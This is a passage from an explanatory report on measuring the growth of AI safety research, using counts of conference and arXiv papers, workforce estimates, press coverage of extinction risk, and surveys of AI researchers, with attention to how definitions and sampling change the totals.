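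A more recent search covers arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It looks for many safety phrases at once and counts each matching paper only once. It found 351 papers for 2021, 427 for 2022, 890 for 2023, 2,191 for 2024 and 3,813 for 2025, almost an elevenfold rise in four years. Some of this rise reflects a change in vocabulary. A phrase such as "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, becomes common in abstracts only some time after people start working on the problem, so searching for today's phrases undercounts the early years and exaggerates the growth.

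### Citation clusters

Papers on the same subject tend to cite one another, so an algorithm can group them by their citations without analysing their text. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used a map of the scientific literature that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had made this way.

They still needed keywords to know where on the map to look. They began with the 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their safety terms. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from these and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. Of these, 6,154 were in clusters on robustness, 5,004 in clusters on interpretability,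 and 4,039 in clusters on reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from people instead of receiving it from a programmer.

This method can find papers that contain none of the keywords, as long as they cite the same literature as papers that do. But each cluster has to be included or excluded as a whole, so the total includes some irrelevant papers and misses relevant ones in clusters about other topics. Toner and Acharya estimated that 79% to 96% of the papers in their robustness and interpretability clusters were relevant. The count may miss a paper on reward learning, for example, if the rest of its cluster is ordinary work on training systems by trial and error. The count cannot be repeated exactly, because the Center updated the map in August 2021 and the eight clusters no longer exist in their original form.

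Most of the papers that Toner and Acharya found concern safety in the broad sense. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. A few small stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign. Toner and Acharya also found a cluster on the risks and future of AI, but described it in an appendix and left it out of the total because it was less technical.

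### Models that read abstracts

A model that reads each title and abstract can use context to classify papers. It can include a safety paper that uses unusual words and exclude a paper about image alignment, but someone still has to define what counts as safety.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also at Georgetown, used a very broad definition that includes safety, security and related concerns. It trained a model to recognise such articles and ran it on a huge collection of academic literature, limited to articles with English titles or abstracts. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315% over the period, and estimates that safety made up 2% of all AI research. The following year's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counts about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%, and again puts the share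 at about 2%. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American organisation. These make up 21% of the total, so the total must be about 56,000.

Much of this research has little to do with catastrophic risk. Its prominent themes include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). The ten companies with the most articles include IBM and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

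In 2026 researchers produced a much narrower count of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main general conferences on machine learning. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and put each paper into one of four classes: the safety of advanced AI, the reliability and explanation of models, ethics and fairness, and general work on making AI more capable. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

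| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

NeurIPS takes place at the end of the year, so the final share for 2026 may be slightly higher. The early figures depend on very few papers. If the model missed nine safety papers in 2019, the true share that year was 0.7% and has since grown about 12-fold instead of 25-fold.

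Silva's figures for ten conferences are very similar: 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of Silva's papers, and Silva used a model from the same DeepSeek family and almost the same four classes. If DeepSeek's models tend to misclassify a certain kind of paper, both counts will have the same error.

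Silva checked the DeepSeek model's results by giving the same instructions to Google's Gemma 4. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when deciding whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. They agreed on only 85% when judging whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's main goals or a side note, and much of that agreement could have been chance. A person then reviewed 30 papers on which the models disagreed about the first decision and found that the DeepSeek model had wrongly kept 18 of them. Silva had told the model to keep doubtful papers at this stage, and a second, more careful reading removed 990 of the 3,172 safety candidates.

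### Why the totals differ

Figures for 2023 are available from several of these counts.

| Papers searched | Method | Safety papers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Language model, narrow definition | 101 |
| Ten conferences (Silva) | Language model, narrow definition | 160 |
| arXiv | Combined keyword query | 890 |
| English-language research articles (ETO) | Trained model, very broad definition | About 7,500 a year on average for 2018–2023 |

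The largest figure is about 75 times the smallest. The gap for 2023 alone is probably wider, because output was growing, so the final year was likely above average. Some of the difference comes from the number of papers searched, since three conferences publish only a small part of AI research. The rest comes mostly from different definitions of safety.

Safety researchers use the word "interpretability" for the study of the insides of neural networks, but researchers throughout machine learning also use it to recommend their methods, for instance when a simple model for diagnosing a disease is easier to follow than a complicated one. Searching arXiv for the word alone therefore returned a large part of general machine learning. Using narrower terms, such as "mechanistic interpretability" (working out the computations that a network performs), cut the number of results severalfold. The narrower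 search finds 34 papers for 2020, 69 for 2021 and 657 for 2025.

By contrast, Toner and Acharya's two interpretability clusters already held 5,004 papers by 2021, including 1,483 in a cluster on extracting decision rules from neural networks. A count that used the narrower terms would exclude nearly all of these papers. Classifying papers with a language model also requires a rule for which interpretability work counts as safety. Silva treated general insight into how models work as safety, explanations for the people a system affects as ethics, and most explanation of ordinary models as reliability. Under these rules, only 19.2% of the 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled "explainability" counted as safety.

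Two counts can also produce similar percentages while including mostly different papers, so similar percentages are weak evidence that the counts measure the same thing. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers and found 2,874 (2.8%) that matched their safety terms but none of their ethics terms. Silva's safety papers were 3.1% of a smaller collection, but Silva's narrower definition excludes most of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers.

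The narrow conference counts are the most useful for a history of catastrophic risk, because they apply one definition to every year and leave out most research on fairness and ordinary reliability. They still include some authors who study neural networks out of curiosity and are not particularly worried about them.

### Why shares are more useful than counts

Research on AI has grown so quickly that almost every topic has more papers than before. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, though this slightly exaggerates the growth because one of the five did not take place in 2014. A topic could therefore have had nearly ten times as many papers at these conferences in 2024 as in 2014 without making up a larger share of the total.

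Measuring safety papers as a share of all accepted papers corrects for the growth of the conferences. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the number of safety papers rose 111-fold, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, while the number of accepted papers rose 4.4-fold. If safety papers had grown only as fast as the conferences, there would have been about 40 in 2026. Their share of accepted papers rose about 25-fold.

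ETO's count of safety papers grew 315% in five years, but AI research as a whole was also growing fast, and safety still made up only about 2% of it. This is consistent with the conference figures. ETO's two estimates of the share end in 2022 and 2023, when safety was still only 1.0% and 1.5% of papers at the three conferences, and the conference share did not jump to 4.2% until 2024.

Safety's share of conference papers can also mislead. It would rise if researchers who used to write blog posts began submitting the same work to conferences, without anyone doing more research. The rise would still be some evidence of legitimacy, because these conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions and most reviewers have no special interest in safety.

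The authors' affiliations suggest that most of the growth came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. Researchers checked the safety papers at the three conferences for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could get. The check misses organisations that are not on the list and roughly a tenth of the affiliations with those that are, and nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but only a very large error would change the overall result. Growth from outside is stronger evidence of legitimacy than growth within the safety organisations would be, because these authors apparently chose the topic without belonging to a group that exists to promote it.

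### What conference papers leave out

A large part of AI safety research never appears at a conference. Juric and colleagues noted that many interesting ideas appeared only in preprints, blog posts and blog comments, and that MIRI had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work. Conference counts also miss rejected papers, most workshop papers, reports on company websites, and research that companies don't publish.

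These gaps affect some parts of the field more than others. Research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems has organisations devoted to it but accounts for only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences. OpenAI researchers wrote or co-wrote 74 of the papers and Anthropic researchers 51. These counts probably understate the two companies' contribution, since both publish a good deal of their safety research on their own sites.

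Preprints fill part of the gap but cannot simply be added to the conference papers. Roytburg and Miller left them out partly because they aren't peer reviewed and partly because authors often post a paper on arXiv while awaiting a conference's decision. Many of the 744 safety papers the three conferences accepted in 2025 are therefore probably among the 3,813 on arXiv or among the previous year's preprints.

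ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so its 12% figure for China's share of AI safety articles is probably too low.

### Counting the people

There is no register of people who work on AI safety. The usual headcounts come from a list of organisations. For the 2025 version, the compiler searched for organisations on the web, partly with an AI research tool, and looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The compiler then made an intuitive guess at how many full-time equivalents each organisation had.

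| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | About 300 | About 600 |
| Policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work | About 100 | About 500 |
| Total | About 400 | About 1,100 |

Taken at face value, the total grew by about 40% a year. Some of this growth probably comes from better searching, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier estimate missed. The technical organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 have about 400 staff in total, whereas the 2022 estimate was 300. Some of those 400 people will have joined after 2022, but others were surely already there but not counted.

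The compiler also fitted a curve to the technical headcount from 2010 to 2025 and got a growth rate of only 21% a year. This is probably too low, because the calculation inflates the early headcounts by assuming that every organisation has had its 2025 staff since the day it opened. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. The method gives about 50 technical researchers for 2015, but someone who was in the field then would have guessed 30 at most.

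Companies are probably the largest source of undercounting. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The compiler based these figures partly on the companies' published research, so people who do unpublished work, or who spend only part of their time on safety, are easy to miss. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) drew on a higher count of about 373 safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of their employees. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

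This is eight times the 2025 list's figure for OpenAI, even after adding the ten OpenAI staff listed under governance. A year of hiring could explain some of the difference, but different definitions probably explain more. Olson was also concerned about factual errors and effects on users' mental health, so the 200 may include many people who work on the everyday safety of ChatGPT. The number who work mainly on catastrophic risk is probably between the two figures.

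The list also undercounts university researchers. It includes some research groups, usually under the name of the professor in charge, but leaves out academics who divide their time between safety and other topics. There may be many of them, given how few of the 2026 conference papers had a link to a known safety organisation. Counting authors instead would include too many people. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people who, between 2020 and 2025, had written papers on safety, in the broad sense, but none on ethics. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper in the collection. The others had written just one, perhaps as a student or as one of many co-authors.

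Some entries in the non-technical figure may be too high. The list includes 25 full-time equivalents at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was on the governance of very advanced AI. It also includes 50 at the European AI Office, which deals with much more than catastrophic risk.

The total is more likely to be too low than too high. The 2025 version also raised the estimates for earlier years, partly because it added people who had already been working on safety for some time. One reader calculated that if future versions do the same, the true number of technical researchers in 2025 would be 50% to 100% higher than the estimate, or between 900 and 1,200.

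### Organisations and newer figures

The 2025 list has about 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. Thirty of the technical organisations started in 2023 or later, and these employ about 40% of the technical staff. The largest of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, has 50 technical staff. The number of organisations is a poor measure of the field's size, because an entry can be anything from a government institute to one researcher working alone. Five of the technical entries have a single full-time equivalent.

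A separate chronology of the field records 24 new organisations in 2024 and 7 in 2025. The fall is weak evidence that fewer organisations were founded, because groups of two or three people can work for a year or more before anyone adds them to a list. Counts for the most recent years are therefore nearly always too low.

No comparable headcount exists for 2026, but training programmes suggest how fast the field could be growing. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in AI safety during the year, about twice the workforce on the 2025 list. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in the field. If only 40% of the 2026 fellows did so, they would add 800 to 1,000 people. The real number may be lower, because some people complete more than one fellowship and organisations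 have too few senior researchers to supervise all the newcomers.

The safety workforce grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, on the more generous estimate. OpenAI's workforce grew by nearly 80% a year, from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. OpenAI grew unusually fast, so it may not be typical of the industry. Still, safety could well have become a larger part of published AI research while its share of the people working on AI stayed the same or even fell.

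## Measuring press coverage

Fear of losing control of AI took up a larger share of newspapers' AI coverage in the mid-2010s than in the 1980s, but still a small one. Even between 2022 and 2024, when AI was constantly in the news, only about 7% of the English-language articles that described harm from AI mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. These figures measure attention, so more coverage doesn't by itself mean that the subject had become more respectable.

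### From archive to series

A researcher first chooses outlets and an archive that holds them. Most articles can be lost at this stage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched GDELT, a free database of world news, for 41 AI terms in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They found links to 1,218,058 articles. Of these, 235,636 came from national news outlets, and 163,314 of those came from outlets whose political leaning a fact-checking site had rated. They could not read almost three-quarters of the remaining articles because of paywalls and dead links. The final sample of 42,853 articles is 3.5% of the original set and leans towards outlets that don't charge readers.

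Search terms also cause errors, especially across languages. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, collected headlines from ten newspapers in English, Spanish, French and German. The *New York Times* writes "A.I." with full stops, and in French "ai" is a form of the verb "to have", so they had to adjust the search for both. Searching for Google's chatbot Bard also returned articles about Shakespeare. Removing duplicates, false hits and articles in the wrong language reduced the set from 1,956 headlines to 1,682.

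The next step, as with conference papers, is to divide the number of articles on a subject by either all articles or AI articles. Dividing by all articles shows how much of the newspaper the subject fills, while dividing by AI articles shows its share of AI coverage. The results can differ a great deal. If the share of AI articles covering a particular fear triples while AI's share of all articles quadruples, AI articles covering that fear grow twelvefold as a share of all articles.

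Many researchers also code each article as positive or negative, but tone is a poor guide to fear of AI. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) used a trained model to sort news articles by tone in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Commission and Parliament. Many of the negative headlines were about start-ups that had gone bankrupt or could not find investors. To track worry about catastrophic risk over time, researchers therefore need a separate code for it.

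### The *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016

The longest series comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), which covers every article the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all. Fast and Horvitz extracted the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in total, and had three paid online workers read each one. The workers rated on five-point scales how closely the paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed. One of the fears was "loss of control", with Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example.

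AI's share of all articles fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. By 2016 it was more than four times its 2009 level, according to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the research. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on the workers' answers, ran it on five years of Reddit comments, and found a similar rise.

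The finding about loss of control depends on only 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles could change the figure for any one year. Some of the 231 are probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers had ticked the box. They chose this rule because the fears were so rare. When they tested it on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not belong. Requiring two votes removed all the errors but also lost 41% of the genuine cases. Such mistakes make the overall level unreliable, but they would create a false trend only if workers made them more often when reading recent articles.

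Fast and Horvitz mention that the 2009 rise followed, among other events, a front-page story about the AAAI's panel on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired that panel.

### The 2010s

A second series covers the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* from January 2010 to May 2021. It contains 3,098 articles that mention AI in the headline or summary, or at least twice in the text. The number of articles per year nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then fell.

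An algorithm grouped these articles by vocabulary into 14 frames, meaning the aspects of AI that the writers emphasised. The frames include business, healthcare, weapons, games, self-driving vehicles and competition with China. The governance frame grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. None of the 14 is about extinction or loss of control. Articles on these subjects did appear in the 2010s, but apparently they were too few or too varied in vocabulary to form a separate group.

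More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation. Bias was the most common. The list of risk terms did not include catastrophe, so these results can't be used to compare coverage of bias with coverage of catastrophe.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles from 2010 to 2024 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* that an archive listed as mainly about AI. They found very little coverage until 2015, a peak in 2019, a dip and then a surge in 2023. Fast and Horvitz saw a sharp rise from 2009, but they counted any article with a relevant paragraph. Passing mentions probably increased several years before newspapers began to publish many articles about AI itself.

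Vicsek and colleagues also had three graduate students code 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT. The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

### Before and after ChatGPT

*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) reports a search of the Nexis news archive on 8 June 2023 for articles containing "existential risk" and AI. The search found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005. About 200 of them were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. Interest picked up from around 2017, well before ChatGPT.

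Nerlich did not divide these counts by the number of AI articles, so they can't show whether the risk took up a larger share of AI coverage. The search phrase is also jargon, so it misses articles that warn in plain words that AI could kill everyone. It can also pick up articles that call AI an existential risk to publishers.

Sanguinetti and Palomo found 273 headlines from the six months before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 from the six months after it. They also built an "AI anxiety" index from nine features of a headline, such as whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether its verb describes a human action, and whether the headline is phrased as a question or mentions a real person or place. The index rose by 10.6% overall, but it fell by 6.8% in the five national papers and rose by 61.4% in the five regional ones.

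Part of the regional rise probably came from a change in which papers supplied the headlines. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the calmest headlines of the ten papers, published 79 of the roughly 100 regional headlines before ChatGPT but only about a third of them afterwards, so the average would have risen even if no paper had changed its style. Sanguinetti and Palomo give separate changes for four of the regional papers, ranging from 16% to 59%, all below the figure for the group.

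The index also relates only loosely to catastrophe. One of its nine features records whether a headline presents AI as a danger, and it covers job losses and discrimination as well as AI escaping human control.

Allaham and colleagues measured coverage of catastrophic risk more directly. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise every harm described in the 42,853 articles in their sample and to sort the harms into categories. They found at least one harm in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

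| Category of risk | Share of the articles that describe a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses, deception and election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual, violent or dangerous material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
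| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the whole sample. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), which gave more attention to the environment.

These percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o against two human coders on 1,060 descriptions of harm, and it put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. They reported only the six of twelve categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases the human coders had identified. The existential category is also narrower than catastrophic risk. For example, a chatbot that explains how to build a biological weapon counts under content safety.

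The choice of categories can change the result as much as the choice of articles. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) repeated the exercise for six countries, using a list of risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had no separate category for existential risk. The nearest category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that described a harm. Because this category also includes ordinary malfunctions, using it to measure coverage of catastrophic risk would give a share nearly three times as high as the earlier one.

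### The lull and the surge of September 2026

Press coverage of AI rose sharply in 2023 and later fell. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues counted 293,729 articles on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in mainstream outlets between January 2022 and July 2025. The monthly count was below 1,000 throughout 2022, reached about twelve times that level by June 2023, and had dropped by nearly half by March 2025. Positive articles were the largest group throughout, and less than 30% of articles were negative.

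Other work, covering 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets between 2018 and 2024, suggests that the language became slightly more negative, but that passages about the future focused more on opportunities. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics had assumed. Journalists in all three countries presented AI as inevitable but its course as uncertain, and often compared it to nuclear weapons.

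*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It identified three main debates about AI, one of them over whether to slow down or speed up its development. No frame in the earlier study of four outlets, which ended in 2021, dealt with that question. The two studies used different methods, so this is only weak evidence of a change.

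By March 2026, catastrophic AI risk seemed to have faded as a topic. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalled the warnings of a few years earlier and said that people had since moved on to using AI for work, school and children's parties.

Attention to AI extinction risk returned in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the result as an online panic among people who had not known that AI researchers discussed such odds. None of the series above extends to September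 2026, so the size of the surge in newspapers is unknown. The post's views cannot be added to a count of articles because they measure something different.

### Separating attention from endorsement

The articles that followed show why a keyword count is a weak sign of legitimacy. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that apocalyptic talk draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the industry of talking the press into a panic. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, pointed out that a warning of extinction also advertises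 the product's power. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage had left readers without enough answers.

A search for AI and words such as "extinction" or "apocalypse" would probably count all of these as coverage of catastrophic risk. Recording the speaker and the stance gives a different result.

| Article | Whose judgement it gives | Stance on the extinction warnings |
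|---|---|---|
| Axios | AI researchers and company heads | The people quoted believe them |
| Lennard | The writer's | A distraction |
| Ball | The writer's | Fantasy, and a distraction |
| Bode | The writer's | False, though careless use of AI could still kill many people |
| Serazio | The writer's | Useful to the companies as marketing |
| Linehan | The writer's | Undecided |

Counting by topic gives six articles, but only one contains an endorsement, which comes from the people it quotes. The six articles are examples, so this proportion can't be generalized to the press as a whole. Bode's article also shows that a single code for stance may not be enough, since a writer can reject one route to mass death and accept another.

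Earlier counts contain the same mixture. When Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies". Nerlich's search also turned up a 2022 article in which Martin Rees, one of the centre's founders, said that human stupidity was a bigger danger than artificial intelligence. Mockery shows only that an idea is well known, since editors seldom give space to dismissing an idea that nobody holds.

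Whom journalists quote also affects an article's tone, as Vicsek and colleagues found in the 208 articles they studied. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those in which nobody quoted had a stake. Seven of the eight articles that quoted activists were mainly negative. A change in tone may therefore reflect only a change in whom journalists quote.

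To measure legitimacy, it is probably most useful to record whether the person giving the warning is an AI specialist. Nerlich did not formally code speakers but noted who was prominent in the British articles. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom appeared in 2007, the astronomer Rees in 2012, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk from about 2014. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, joined them in 2023. Some specialists had spoken earlier, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote a newspaper article with Hawking in 2014. Still, the move from famous outsiders towards leading specialists is better evidence of growing legitimacy than the rise in the number of articles.

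Researchers can also code stance with a ready-made scheme, such as the one in *VET* (Morris, 2026). *VET* classifies statements about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, or roughly whether AI is good or bad, how well it works and where it is heading. It uses these to compare four common narratives, called Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. Such a scheme could separate critics who think AI is too powerful from those who think it hardly works, whom a positive-or-negative code would group together.

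### Whether the press overplays extinction

Critics have said for years that journalists give extinction too much coverage. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's argument that the press emphasizes extinction at the expense of discrimination, inequality and environmental damage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* adds that dystopian portrayals of AI have far outweighed utopian ones.

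Counts of headlines and articles contradict the claim that press coverage of AI is gloomy. Sanguinetti and Palomo found more positive headlines than negative ones both before and after ChatGPT's release, although the negative share grew. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. Nielsen also cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of AI articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement.

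The 27-country sample partly supports Weiss-Blatt's comparison of existential risk with present harms. Among articles that described a harm, discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0% and privacy in 13.6%, each nearly twice the share for existential risk. But existential risk appeared almost four times as often as environmental damage.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different things. A share averaged over nearly three years can be low even if extinction fills the front pages for two weeks, and an article count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page. Bode's claim was about a few weeks in September 2026, so a sample ending in October 2024 can't confirm or refute it. Whether 7% of the coverage of harms is too much also depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. That share will seem far too small to someone who puts the chance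 at 10%, and a waste of space to someone who considers the idea science fiction. In December 2024 a contributor to Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, made the opposite complaint to Weiss-Blatt's, urging reporters to stop dismissing talk of human-level AI as a marketing stunt.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained concerned about its present harms. This counts against the worry that such stories distract readers from bias or disinformation, but it doesn't show whether editors who run a story about extinction drop one about bias to make room for it.

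## Reading surveys of AI researchers

Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% to 70%. Researchers as a group apparently came to value safety research more without raising their estimate of the danger. Surveys like these are the best evidence of what researchers think in private, but only about one in six invited researchers took part, and small changes in a question can change the answers a lot.

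### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013 some people worried about superintelligent AI, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. To find out how expert opinion was distributed, Müller and Bostrom (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of these 549 people, 170 (31%) replied. Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (an existential catastrophe). On average they gave the worst outcome 18%.

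This average depends heavily on who replied. Attendees of the general intelligence conferences sent 72 of the 170 replies and put the probability of the worst outcome at 24%. The most-cited authors put it at 8%, though only 29 of them answered. The 8% is a better guide to mainstream opinion at the time, since the attendees had chosen to go to a conference on human-level AI.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run a much larger survey four times. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever their topic. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the answers can show changes over time. Most of the results below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

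| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | About 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

In 2016 and 2022 the survey covered authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The addition makes little difference to comparisons between years, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors surveyed in 2023 held very similar opinions to the full sample.

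In 2024, 1,580 researchers took part in a fourth wave. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates for advanced AI kept moving closer.

### A steady risk and a rising priority

The first question measures a belief about the future. Respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among the same kind of outcomes that Müller and Bostrom used. For the second question, respondents say how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". This is a judgement about what deserves money and effort, which is close to the definition of legitimacy.

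A researcher in 2016 could put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and still think the problem too vague to work on. If many researchers thought this way, the subject could gain legitimacy without anyone becoming more pessimistic. They would only have to be convinced that useful work was possible, or that working on the problem was respectable.

Expecting human-level AI sooner doesn't explain the change either. The expected date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, while support for more safety research rose by 19 percentage points. It then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but support rose by only 2 points.

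Most of the rise seems to have come before ChatGPT's release, because the 2022 wave ran from June to August, months earlier. Only 167 people answered the priority question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, which gives margins of error of about 8 and 6 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to account for the 19-point rise, though it could easily account for the 2-point rise that followed.

The date of the rise is less certain than the rise itself. In 2022, 27% of the people who began the survey did not finish it. If none of them wanted more safety research, the true share that year was about 50%, and nearly all the growth came after ChatGPT's release. They are very unlikely to have all held the same view, but a smaller bias is possible. Only 5% dropped out in 2023, so the 70% figure is little affected.

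The priority question also defines safety broadly, as any AI research whose main aim is to reduce potential risks from AI systems, so a researcher worried about biased hiring software could also say it should have higher priority. Grace and colleagues partly tested this in 2023 by giving half the respondents an extra example about bias, which did not change the answers. This is weak evidence about what respondents had in mind, because many could already have been thinking of bias.

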